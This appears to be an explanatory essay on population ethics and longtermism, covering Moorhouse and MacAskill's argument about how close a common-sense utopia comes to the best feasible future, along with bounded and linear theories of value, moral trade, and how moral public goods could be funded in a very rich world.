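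These figures compare the sizes of two problems but leave out how hard each is to solve, which MacAskill considers the weakest part of his case. If value is a product of many factors, improving one would achieve little in absolute terms while the others stayed low. In the comments on MacAskill's launch post, another reader says that rights for digital minds might protect them from harm but could also leave humans a powerless minority. The reader suggests that preventing extinction is one of the more reliable ways to help.

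A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that near-best futures are rare but questions whether anyone should aim for them. He compares society to a ship in uncharted water. If the ship will probably never find the one ideal island, its crew might do better to repair it and keep moving toward better regions. MacAskill proposes something fairly similar. He warns that some 20th-century utopian movements did extraordinary harm, and he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He therefore wants society to reach viatopia, his term for a condition in which catastrophic risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection.

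Moorhouse worries that low percentages make good futures sound barren. He points out that even the present world, with all its pain and harm removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Suppose the present world is worth 1 unit, common-sense utopia 1,000 and the best feasible future 1 million. Common-sense utopia would then have only 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future, even though reaching it would be the greatest improvement in history.

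## Which theories of value count a satisfied world as near the best?

The value of a whole world need not level off with resources as one person's satisfaction does, because a world can use more resources to support more people, and each new person's first meal benefits her as much as anyone else's first meal benefited them. If the world's value did level off in the same way, Premise 5 would be easy to defend, because a society that had satisfied everyone would gain little from more resources.

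Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how the value a civilisation could achieve grows with the resources it controls. Value grows in proportion to resources on linear views and has an upper limit on bounded views. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources. Such views would make it worth taking a high risk of extinction just to settle space slightly sooner.

### Linear views

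On the total view, which is the standard linear view, a second happy galaxy adds as much value as the first. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, unless someone else put the other galaxies to excellent use. Common-sense utopia needs roughly one star out of 10²², so it would achieve about one part in 10²², even if it used that star as well as possible.

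Filling every galaxy may not be enough either, because some uses of resources could be far better than others. Suppose the best use of a star is worth 1,000 units and a typical use is worth 1. A civilisation that put every star to a typical use would achieve 0.1% of the possible total. To become mostly great, it would have to put nearly half its stars to the best use. If the best use were only twice as good as a typical one, the civilisation could become mostly great with typical uses alone.

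Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some uses of resources to produce much more value than others. A few health programmes do far more good per dollar than most, and in one survey over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence, since intensity is not the same as value. A better reason is that future designers could choose from an astronomical number of possible minds and activities, so it would be a coincidence if the lives people want were among the most valuable per unit of energy.

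They add that anyone unsure about the size of the gaps should expect large ones, but this depends on the units. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be twice or 1,000 times as good as a typical one. If a typical use is worth 1 in both cases, the best use is worth 501 on average, so a typical use is about 0.2% as good. If the best use is worth 1 in both cases, a typical use is worth about 0.25 on average, or 25% as much.

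### The trouble with unlimited value

Linear views have consequences that many people find absurd. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is at least 10¹⁷ times as good as a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Someone who holds a linear view may still refuse the gamble, since she can think it wrong to risk everyone's lives however good the possible outcome. But to most people the gamble doesn't seem like the better prospect.

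Nick Beckstead, in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), shows how a series of sensible choices can lead to such gambles. God gives a dying woman a ticket with a 99.99% chance of one more happy year. The devil offers to multiply the prize by ten if she lets him reduce her chance of winning by one part in 10,000. The trade looks excellent, as does each later trade on the same terms. After 100,000 trades, her prize in happy years is a 1 followed by 100,000 zeros, but her chance of winning it is about 1 in 22,000.

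She can avoid this only by refusing a trade that looks excellent, or by ranking the tickets in a circle. Someone who maximises expected value will eventually refuse if value has a ceiling, but may keep trading if value is unlimited. Beckstead calls refusing timid and trading to the end reckless, and finds both very hard to accept. So the absurdity of the gamble is a reason to doubt linear views, but bounded views have a similar problem.

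Unlimited value is also a problem if the future might have no end. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that the total value of an endless future is typically infinite, which makes it hard to rank one endless future above another. Being certain that civilisation will end doesn't always solve this problem. If the chance of surviving beyond year *n* is 1/*n*, civilisation will certainly end, but its expected length is infinite.

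The paper assigns endless futures infinite values that still reflect small differences between them. A future worth 1 every year forever has the value ω, and the same future with nothing in its first year has the value ω − 1. This lets someone with a linear view rank many endless futures. But if an endless future is feasible, this approach also makes her even fussier, because any utopia that eventually ends would be worth an infinitely small share of the best.

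### A ceiling on the value of the universe

The most natural bounded view puts a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this view gives little support for optimism. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and it may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth value curve is almost a straight line.

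Suppose a universe with *n* units of good has a value of *n*/(*n* + 1 million), which stays below 1 however large *n* is. Other civilisations supply a million units, and humanity can add at most one. If humanity adds half a unit, it adds 50.00001% of the value it could have added. The ceiling makes humanity's contribution matter less, but a small utopia still falls about as far short of the best humanity could do as it does on a linear view.

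A universal ceiling also makes our decisions depend on distant strangers. In one of Beckstead's examples, world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then prove that the universe is infinite and contains many flourishing civilisations far away. With a universal ceiling, the system would now be much less worth building, even though it would protect the same people.

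### A ceiling on what humanity adds

An optimist can avoid both results by applying the ceiling to the difference that humanity makes. The ceiling must also be low, because if getting near it took a billion galaxies, common-sense utopia would still be worth almost nothing by comparison.

As an illustration, let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and let *x* units be worth

v(x) = x/(x + 1)

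One unit is then worth 0.5, ten units are worth 0.91, and no amount is worth more than 1. Let *x* units of bad things, such as suffering, be worth −x/(x + 1). If a future contains *g* units of good and *b* units of bad, there are two ways to combine them:

- **Separate counting:** v(g) + v(−b)
- **Joint counting:** v(g − b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and nothing bad. On this curve, the flawless future is worth 5/6, or 0.83, whether we count goods and bads separately or jointly. The flawed future is worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 if we count them separately and 9/10 = 0.90 if we count them jointly, so the flawless future is better only if we count separately.

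If goods and bads are counted separately, a tiny proportion of bad can keep a large civilisation from being mostly great. Suppose people fill all 10²² reachable stars, and one star system is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The goods are very near their upper limit, so they contribute almost exactly 1. The bads are still on the steep part of the curve and contribute −0.5, which leaves the civilisation just short of mostly great. The same proportion of today's world wealth of about $400 trillion would be four-millionths of a cent. An even smaller proportion of bad would be enough if bads count for more than goods, or if there is no limit on how much they can subtract.

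But under separate counting, the total amount of bad matters, not its share, and this gives the optimist a possible argument. The table shows the value of civilisations in which 1% of everything is bad.

| Star systems filled | Separate counting | Joint counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With separate counting, a civilisation of ten star systems is mostly great despite its flaws, but one that keeps growing with the same share of flaws ends up no better than extinction. Separate counting can therefore be easygoing if humanity stays fairly close to Earth, but it is fussy if humanity spreads widely, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think likely. A mostly great future would also be easier to reach if no large civilisation could get rid of every bad, because the best feasible future, against which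 others are measured, might then fall short of the ceiling too.

Joint counting largely supports the optimist. A large future can come close to the upper limit on value even if it wastes most of its resources and contains a good deal of suffering, as long as the goods exceed the bads by enough.

### Objections to joint counting

One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's several objections to joint counting is that a tiny change can make a very large difference to the value of the whole. If a million galaxies are full of bads, and just enough galaxies are full of goods to cancel them, the whole is worth nothing under joint counting, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole half as good as it could possibly be. It seems strange that one star system could matter so much among millions of galaxies.

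The optimist can answer that part of the strangeness comes from letting goods cancel bads at all. The galaxies also cancel out on a linear view, so the whole is worth exactly one utopia. Joint counting adds only the claim that one utopia has a large share of the value of the best possible world, which anyone with an easygoing view already believes.

Any view that puts a ceiling on humanity's own contribution, including one with separate counting, can also violate stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose other civilisations supply either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and humanity must choose between two plans.

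| Plan | Humanity adds if others supply 0 | Humanity adds if others supply 10 | Possible totals | Average value of humanity's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 or 20 | 0.91 |
| Uneven | 21 | 1 | 21 or 11 | 0.73 |

The uneven plan is better for the universe, since it produces totals of 11 or 21 rather than 10 or 20. But the steady plan scores higher, because each unit humanity adds beyond the first few is worth little. This seems to me the most damaging objection, since it is hard to defend making the universe worse just to make humanity's own contribution more reliable.

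Finally, joint counting may favour extinction if there is no floor on how bad a future can be, or only a very low one. If the worst feasible future were 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, extinction would be better than a 99.98% chance of the best future with a 0.02% chance of the worst. Separate counting without a floor has the same problem.

A higher floor would fix this but cause a different problem. In a world already close to the floor, further suffering would hardly count. People there could be right to accept a 50–50 gamble between adding any amount of new suffering and adding enough good to offset the existing suffering.

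Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a small share of the possible views and not very plausible. The objections to easygoing views have force, but their small share is little evidence against them, because one view among many can still be the one that best fits what people believe on reflection.

### Would another billion years matter less?

Beckstead argues more directly against the idea that flourishing matters less once there has been a lot of it. Suppose our descendants have flourished for 100 trillion years and then discover they could continue for another 10⁸⁰ years. If value has a ceiling low enough to affect any decision today, they have nearly reached it, and the extra years are worth almost nothing. Beckstead finds this conclusion very hard to believe.

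Many people feel that founding one last colony would matter less after 100 trillion years of civilisation than after one billion. Beckstead suspects that they are confusing proportions with amounts. In one experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. He admits that he would need more tests to show that the same mistake explains the feeling about colonies.

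Someone might accept a ceiling on the value of people who live at the same time, but not on the value of people who live one after another. Beckstead replies that, under the theory of relativity, two distant planets can exist at the same time for one observer and one after the other for an observer on a fast-moving comet, and the value of the world shouldn't depend on the observer.

Levelling off can also lead to excessive caution. Suppose the next era has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −100, which gives it an expected value of 80. If past happiness has reduced the value of another good era by 95%, but a bad era would still be worth −100, the expected value becomes 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. People should then prefer an era worth nothing. Joint counting avoids this by reducing the badness of the bad era as well, but then an era full of suffering would hardly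 matter if enough happiness had come before it.

These cases are strong objections to the claim that a long future adds nothing. They are weaker objections to an optimist who finds the 0.001% gamble even harder to accept than a low value for the extra 10⁸⁰ years. Beckstead knows of no consistent set of principles that avoids every hard case, and suggests continuing to use the inconsistent ones "tastefully".

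### When only copies add less

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) suggests that value levels off with repetition rather than with size. It builds on the intuition that a world of varied, excellent lives is better than a world with the same number of lives, all copies of the best one. The paper is MacAskill's draft of an idea he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

Most theories of population imply that the world of copies is better than the varied world. If we raised every life in the varied world to the level of the best one, most people would be better off and no one would be worse off. The result would have the same levels of wellbeing as the world of copies, so the two would be equally good on any theory based only on those levels.

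The saturation view places every possible kind of experience on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its spot and a small area around it, but the brightness at any spot has a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences minus the total brightness of its bad ones. As a rough example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of life and resources for 100,000 lives, and *n* lives of one kind are worth n/(n + 100).

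| How the lives are spread | Total value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Evenly over 10 kinds | 9.9 | 2% |
| Evenly over all 1,000 kinds | 500 | 100% |

The saturation view is bounded, but it doesn't help the optimist. In replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that if the view is right, a near-best future is a very narrow target. A future full of joyful and varied human lives could still lack most possible kinds of experience, because only very different minds could have them.

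Elliott Thornley questions the view's starting point, arguing that replacing copies with varied lives makes some people's lives worse without making anyone's better. MacAskill replies that many people would not choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they never got bored, and that a world can be like a life in this respect. Another reader answers that a good experience is good for the person who has it, even if others have had one like it.

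The same reader suspects that there are far more possible experiences than anyone will ever have. If so, even on the saturation view, value could grow almost linearly with a civilisation's resources, as long as the civilisation kept finding new kinds of experience.

Bad experiences are harder to fit into this view. If they saturate the same way good ones do, a thousand different tortures are worse than the same torture repeated a thousand times, even if the victims suffer equally. MacAskill suggests counting all bad experiences as a single kind, which would remove this difference.

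### Views that give no score

All these comparisons assume that any two futures can be ranked, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "a very substantive assumption". Someone might think that common-sense utopia and a civilisation spread over many galaxies are good in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equally good. In that case, there may be no gamble between the best future and extinction that is exactly as good as common-sense utopia, and the utopia would then have no score.

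An optimist who thinks this can't claim that common-sense utopia has 90% of the value of the best future. But she can deny that it has only a tiny fraction of that value, and she may be able to say that no feasible future is better. Her view may be closer to what easygoing liberals have in mind than any formula that caps value. It is less convincing when the larger civilisation has everything that common-sense utopia has and more, because it is then hard to see why the two can't be compared.

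### Splitting belief between theories

Few people are certain which theory of value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives a one-third chance to each of three utilitarian views: one with no bounds on value, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with a ceiling but no floor. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Future | No bounds | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
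| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, which is mostly great but well short of near-best.

This average treats the difference between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views. The views themselves don't require this, because each fixes only the ratios within its own column. Multiplying a whole column by any positive number wouldn't change what the view implies.

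We could also choose the units by finding something on which two views seem to agree. The view without bounds and the view with only a ceiling both count suffering in full, so presumably they agree on how bad the worst future is. To make them match, we multiply the unbounded column by 10,000. The two views with ceilings seem to agree about good futures, so their columns can stay as they are.

In these units, common-sense utopia is worth 0.87 on average, and the best future about 3,334. The utopia's share of the best future's value falls from 53% to less than 0.03%, although the person's beliefs have not changed.

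The choice of units can also reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

| Units | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
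| Matched on the points where views agree | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the units that give 0.533 because those units depend on the size of the reachable universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which made the best feasible future far better on an unbounded view. These units set the value of that future at 1, so someone using them would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight, even in choices whose effects had not changed.

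A third method adjusts the views so that they all have the same spread of values over the likely futures. The cautious plan then comes out slightly ahead of the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give unbounded views more influence than bounded ones in choices between futures better than extinction, so someone who is unsure should be fussy in practice.

They also mention the reply that someone with an unbounded view who didn't yet know what the world was like would most want influence in worlds where enormous or even infinite value was possible. She might give up nearly all her influence in a world like ours to get it. The two bounded views would then have almost all the influence here, and common-sense utopia would score about 0.8, which is mostly great but not near-best.

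## Could bargaining between different moral views close the gap?

People who hold different theories of value don't have to agree on one if bargaining can give each of them most of what they want. This gives the optimist another route to a near-best future. Even if Premise 5 is false and most people care little about the best outcome, a minority who care a great deal about it might be able to get it by trading with them.

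A moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each side thinks improves the world. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on farms, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they value much more.

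Even people with opposing moral views can trade. If one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another $1,000 to a campaign against it, their gifts roughly cancel out, so both may prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

Americans seem open to such deals, at least in surveys where no real money is at stake. In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) describes asking 2,244 of them to imagine that they and a stranger were each about to give $100 to opposite causes, but could agree to give the money to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. When the causes were the two main political parties, 86% accepted, and when the causes were for and against abortion rights, 73% did. Pelc put a similar question to 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 83% accepted. Strong partisans were less willing (78%)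 than moderate ones (88%). A website called Repledge tried to arrange real trades of this kind before the 2012 election but never completed one. Ord suspects legal problems, while Pelc blames a lack of funds.

The specific worry Pelc's participants chose most often was that the other person would not keep the deal. Ord adds that Victoria has to believe Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. A contract can penalise a broken promise, but it can't show what someone would have done without the deal. Moral trade could even encourage bad behaviour, since a man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop.

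### Dividing the galaxies

A group gives up the least when it bargains with people whose wants can be fully met. In an example from Forethought, most people think common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, and a smaller group holds the total view. The majority takes the Milky Way and leaves the minority every other galaxy humanity can reach. The majority gets far more than the one star it needs, and the minority gives up only one galaxy in about 20 billion.

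If the minority starts with 1% of the galaxies and ends up with nearly all of them, the world becomes almost 100 times as good by the minority's standards, and the majority loses almost nothing it cares about.

The minority still needs something to offer. Most people may prefer resources that are nearby, available soon and certain, while someone who cares only about the total may not mind where or when she gets hers. She could therefore trade her share of the nearby stars for many distant galaxies, accepting the risk that aliens may occupy some of them.

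Bargaining works only if neither side minds much what the other does with its share. If most people were repelled by a galaxy full of blissful beings with no knowledge or friends, or wanted distant galaxies left untouched, they would demand much more in return or refuse to trade.

### Does plenty make people easier to bargain with?

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that enormous growth would make sharing more attractive than fighting, even for selfish people. He imagines two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources and assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of what each party has (η = 1). In the table, each party starts with half a unit. The last column shows the highest chance of failure a party should accept when trying to take everything, if the alternative is an equal split and a party that fails keeps its original half.

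| Growth in total resources | What the other party has if one takes 90% | Utility gained from an equal split | Utility gained from taking everything | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 63% |
| A thousandfold | 100 | 6.91 | 7.60 | 9% |

If a party that starts with half of all wealth ends up with only a tenth, it is much poorer after growth of 50% but 200 times richer after thousandfold growth. Taking everything would then be little better than an equal split, so even a modest risk of failure makes trying to take it a mistake. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia". Billionaires could keep their rank and build starships, while the world's poorest people would have spacecraft that only reach orbit. He wants experts to draft agreements for sharing such gains early, so that governments have them ready once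 AI makes this growth look likely.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, reaches a similar conclusion. There is more to steal from a rich neighbour, but a rich thief gains less from each stolen dollar. With η = 1, these effects cancel out, so doubling your fortune by robbing an equally rich neighbour adds the same utility however rich you both are. But the richer you are, the more you lose if the robbery ruins you, so you should accept a wider range of deals.

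As Assadi points out, the shape of this curve reflects present-day human psychology and could change. If a party's utility instead rose in proportion to its resources, it would accept a risk of about 50% in the thousandfold case, so Drexler's argument would give someone who wants as many galaxies as possible much less reason for restraint.

Bargains can also fail even when both sides would gain from them. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of what they would fight over, but nothing would then stop it from using its new strength to demand the rest.

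Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible. Assadi is less sure, because technology may help deceivers as much as it helps honest parties. He cites a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection software that looked sound but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

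### When both sides want everything

Two groups with linear preferences have much less to gain from bargaining with each other. Each wants as much as possible of the same resources, so neither would settle for a single galaxy.

Groups with different moral views might still agree on a hybrid good, something both value highly for different reasons. If one group cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group owns half of all resources, and using everything to build a society of such beings would achieve a fraction *h* of each group's ideal. If the groups stay apart, each achieves half of what it could with all the resources. If they build the hybrid society everywhere, each achieves *h*. Both therefore gain from the deal only if *h* is above one half, and even a perfect hybrid (*h* = 1) only doubles what each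 group gets.

A hundred equal groups could in principle gain a hundredfold, but only if one kind of society were nearly ideal by all their standards. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes this as unlikely in most cases, because each linear view probably has its own very specific best use of resources.

Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other, but either could trade with an environmentalist. Pelc argues similarly that political trade depends on issues that one side cares about much more than the other, and that these become rarer when people's opinions on every issue match their party's.

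Much therefore depends on how many resources people with the best linear view have before trading starts. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the right kind, about one in 100 people with linear preferences would be. Suppose everyone with linear preferences starts equally rich, and together they buy nearly all the galaxies from everyone else. Those altruists would end up with about 1% of the galaxies. Unless they found good hybrids, the future would be worth little more than 1% of the best by their standards.

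The timing of the bargain could change this. Suppose someone wants a comfortable life and, much less strongly, as many galaxies as she can get. While she is poor, she might gladly sell her claim to distant galaxies in exchange for comfort. Once AI has made her rich, she already has that comfort, and only an offer of more galaxies would persuade her to trade. People who want to use the galaxies well could therefore buy claims for less by making deals early. But early deals would also commit people before they had thought much about what the galaxies should be used for, and a poor seller might later regret accepting so little.

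### Something everyone values a little

Large numbers of people can do better than this if they share even a weak preference. For example, many people want poverty in distant countries to end, but few want it enough to pay for much of the work themselves. Christiano calls something like this a moral public good, because many people want it for moral reasons and nobody can be excluded from it once it exists. The economist Milton Friedman described the same problem much earlier.

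Forethought models how such goods could get funding in a very rich world. Each person can buy basics for herself (*x*), simulations of herself (*y*), or a shared good (*g*) that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Her utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

She cares about the total spent on the shared good, whoever pays for it. But she values a dollar spent on simulations of herself five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. There are ten billion people, and the world has $100 trillion to spend.

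Suppose first that one ruler owns everything. When she has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to her utility. This gain falls to 0.025 at $400. After that, simulations add more utility per dollar, so she spends the rest of the $100 trillion on them.

If the money is divided equally, each person has $10,000. Without coordination, everyone reasons as the ruler did and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations.

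If everyone can agree to contribute together, each dollar a person gives up comes with a dollar from everybody else, so the shared good gets $10 billion. To her, this is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. She stops buying simulations and spends only $100 on basics, the point at which the value of another dollar of basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05. She gives the other $9,900 to the shared good.

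| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Nobody in the last row has become more generous. This matters for premise 4 because the surplus could go to a moral cause even if everyone stayed almost entirely selfish.

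The result changes abruptly with how many people take part. If six billion do, a contributed dollar is worth 0.03 to each of them and they still give up their simulations, but if only four billion do, it is worth 0.02 and the shared good gets nothing. Forethought thinks people may well value their own projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and finds a ratio of a few billion somewhat plausible. If a thousand people owned nearly all the capital, even perfect coordination among them would achieve nothing at any of these ratios.

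The result doesn't hold for people who give a fixed share of their money regardless of how much each dollar achieves. If everyone spent 2% on shared goods, those goods would get $2 trillion with or without coordination.

Spreading wealth widely can also reduce what is left for the shared good. Suppose everyone insisted on $400 of basics and wanted nothing else for themselves. A single ruler would then leave almost all of the $100 trillion for the shared good, but ten billion people would leave $96 trillion. The difference can be larger if people's own wants fade gradually and they can't coordinate, because one person's wants fade after far less spending than the combined wants of ten billion people.

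### Why people might not pay

Everyone in the model prefers the coordinated outcome to the uncoordinated one, but each person would do better still if all the others paid and she didn't. The table shows her utility in each case.

| | She contributes $9,900 | She contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else contributes | 505 | 755 |
| Nobody else contributes | 10 | 260 |

Whatever the others do, she gains 250 by keeping her money. If everyone follows this reasoning, they all end up with 260 instead of 505.

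One solution is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign it. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but a single stubborn or confused person can ruin it. If it requires 90%, each person may hope that enough others will sign. Someone who signs gains about 196 if her signature decides the outcome but loses 250 if the contract would have succeeded without her. She should therefore sign only if her signature is at least about 1.3 times as likely to be decisive as unnecessary. With billions of people, that is almost never true.

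According to Forethought, paying signatories a small reward if the contract fails barely changes this. Matching people's donations would help, but someone has to supply the matching money. Forethought is less certain about schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid in earlier rounds.

Advanced technology could create a new way to free-ride. If a person expects others to fund the shared good, she could alter her mind so that she no longer values it. She would then sincerely refuse to pay, but the good she once wanted would still come into existence. The organisers could announce that they will count everyone who ever valued the good, but people might alter their minds before the announcement.

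Forethought therefore thinks taxation is the best available method, even though governments also tax people for goods they don't value. It favours sharing power widely under a small number of governments. With many governments, the free-rider problem returns, since each would prefer the others to pay.

A more speculative solution relies on a kind of acausal trade. If the universe contains vast numbers of decision-makers who reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about what the rest will choose. Someone who keeps her money should then expect the others to keep theirs, so she can't free-ride. For this reason, even a single ruler might fund the shared good. But she would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that distant strangers decide as she does.

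### Is the shared good the best one?

Coordination helps people get what they jointly want, which may not be what is most valuable. They might pay to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to keep most of space as a nature reserve. Someone who sees no value in empty space would rather they spent the money on themselves. Forethought doubts that such cases will dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

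A group may also choose a good that appeals only to its own members. For example, a nationalist might value benefits to her nation 100 times as much as the good that all of humanity shares. For each dollar she contributes, a deal with a billion compatriots is worth 100 × 1 billion to her and a deal with ten billion people is worth 1 × 10 billion, so she does ten times better by leaving out the rest of humanity.

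Even a good that all humans value might be far from the best. People may care most about minds like their own, although other kinds of mind might get more joy or freedom from the same resources. If the shared good produced a tenth as much value per dollar as the best one, then on a linear view, spending $99 trillion of $100 trillion on it would achieve only about 10% of the possible value.

Forethought is hopeful that people with very different values may all care at least slightly about what is truly best, if there is an objective moral truth, which would make that a natural thing for them to fund together. But as with any moral public good, they would need to recognise it and want it.

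### Threats, rulers and majorities

If people can make binding deals, they can also make binding threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could commit to mistreating many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources to put toward what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she mistreats animals she would otherwise have left alone.

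A few threats, if carried out, could cancel out much of the good. Suppose a dollar spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as the best-spent dollar does good. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm slightly outweighs the good from spending the other 99% as well as possible. People with the best moral views may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose much of their wealth to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

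A law against threats would help, but Forethought doubts that all sides would accept one and keep to it. It also admits it has not studied the problem closely. Researchers publish little about threats, partly because drawing attention to them could make them more common.

If power were concentrated, fewer moral views would be represented in the bargaining. If one person in 1,000 held the best view and ten people picked at random ruled the world, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of the ten held it. With ten thousand rulers picked the same way, at least one almost certainly would.

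Majority rule can shut out a minority too. Most people might ban an activity they merely have no use for, even though a few people value it above everything else. If the majority made the ban permanent before any bargaining began, the minority would have no chance to offer something in return for permission.

### Which views could trade satisfy?

Forethought judges how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future under different theories of value. The table compares a world where people spend a small but significant share of resources on carrying out threats with one where they carry out none.

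| Theory of value | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, counted jointly, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, but unlikely unless its aims fit well with others' | Unlikely, for the same reason |
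| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The second column looks too optimistic for separate counting, under which a single terrible star system can keep a large civilisation from being mostly great. Preventing threats would not be enough, because suffering from neglect counts just as much. The people who cared about that suffering would also have to negotiate an end to nearly all of it, including in places whose owners saw nothing wrong.

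For linear views, the moral public goods model is more encouraging than trade between two groups, because it could direct almost all resources to one purpose. That would require billions of people to share power, contribute their share and value the right thing at least slightly.

Satiable views can be satisfied with very few resources, so Forethought recommends giving people who hold them a small share of the total. Even someone who thinks a linear view is probably correct would lose very little by setting aside one galaxy in case she is wrong.
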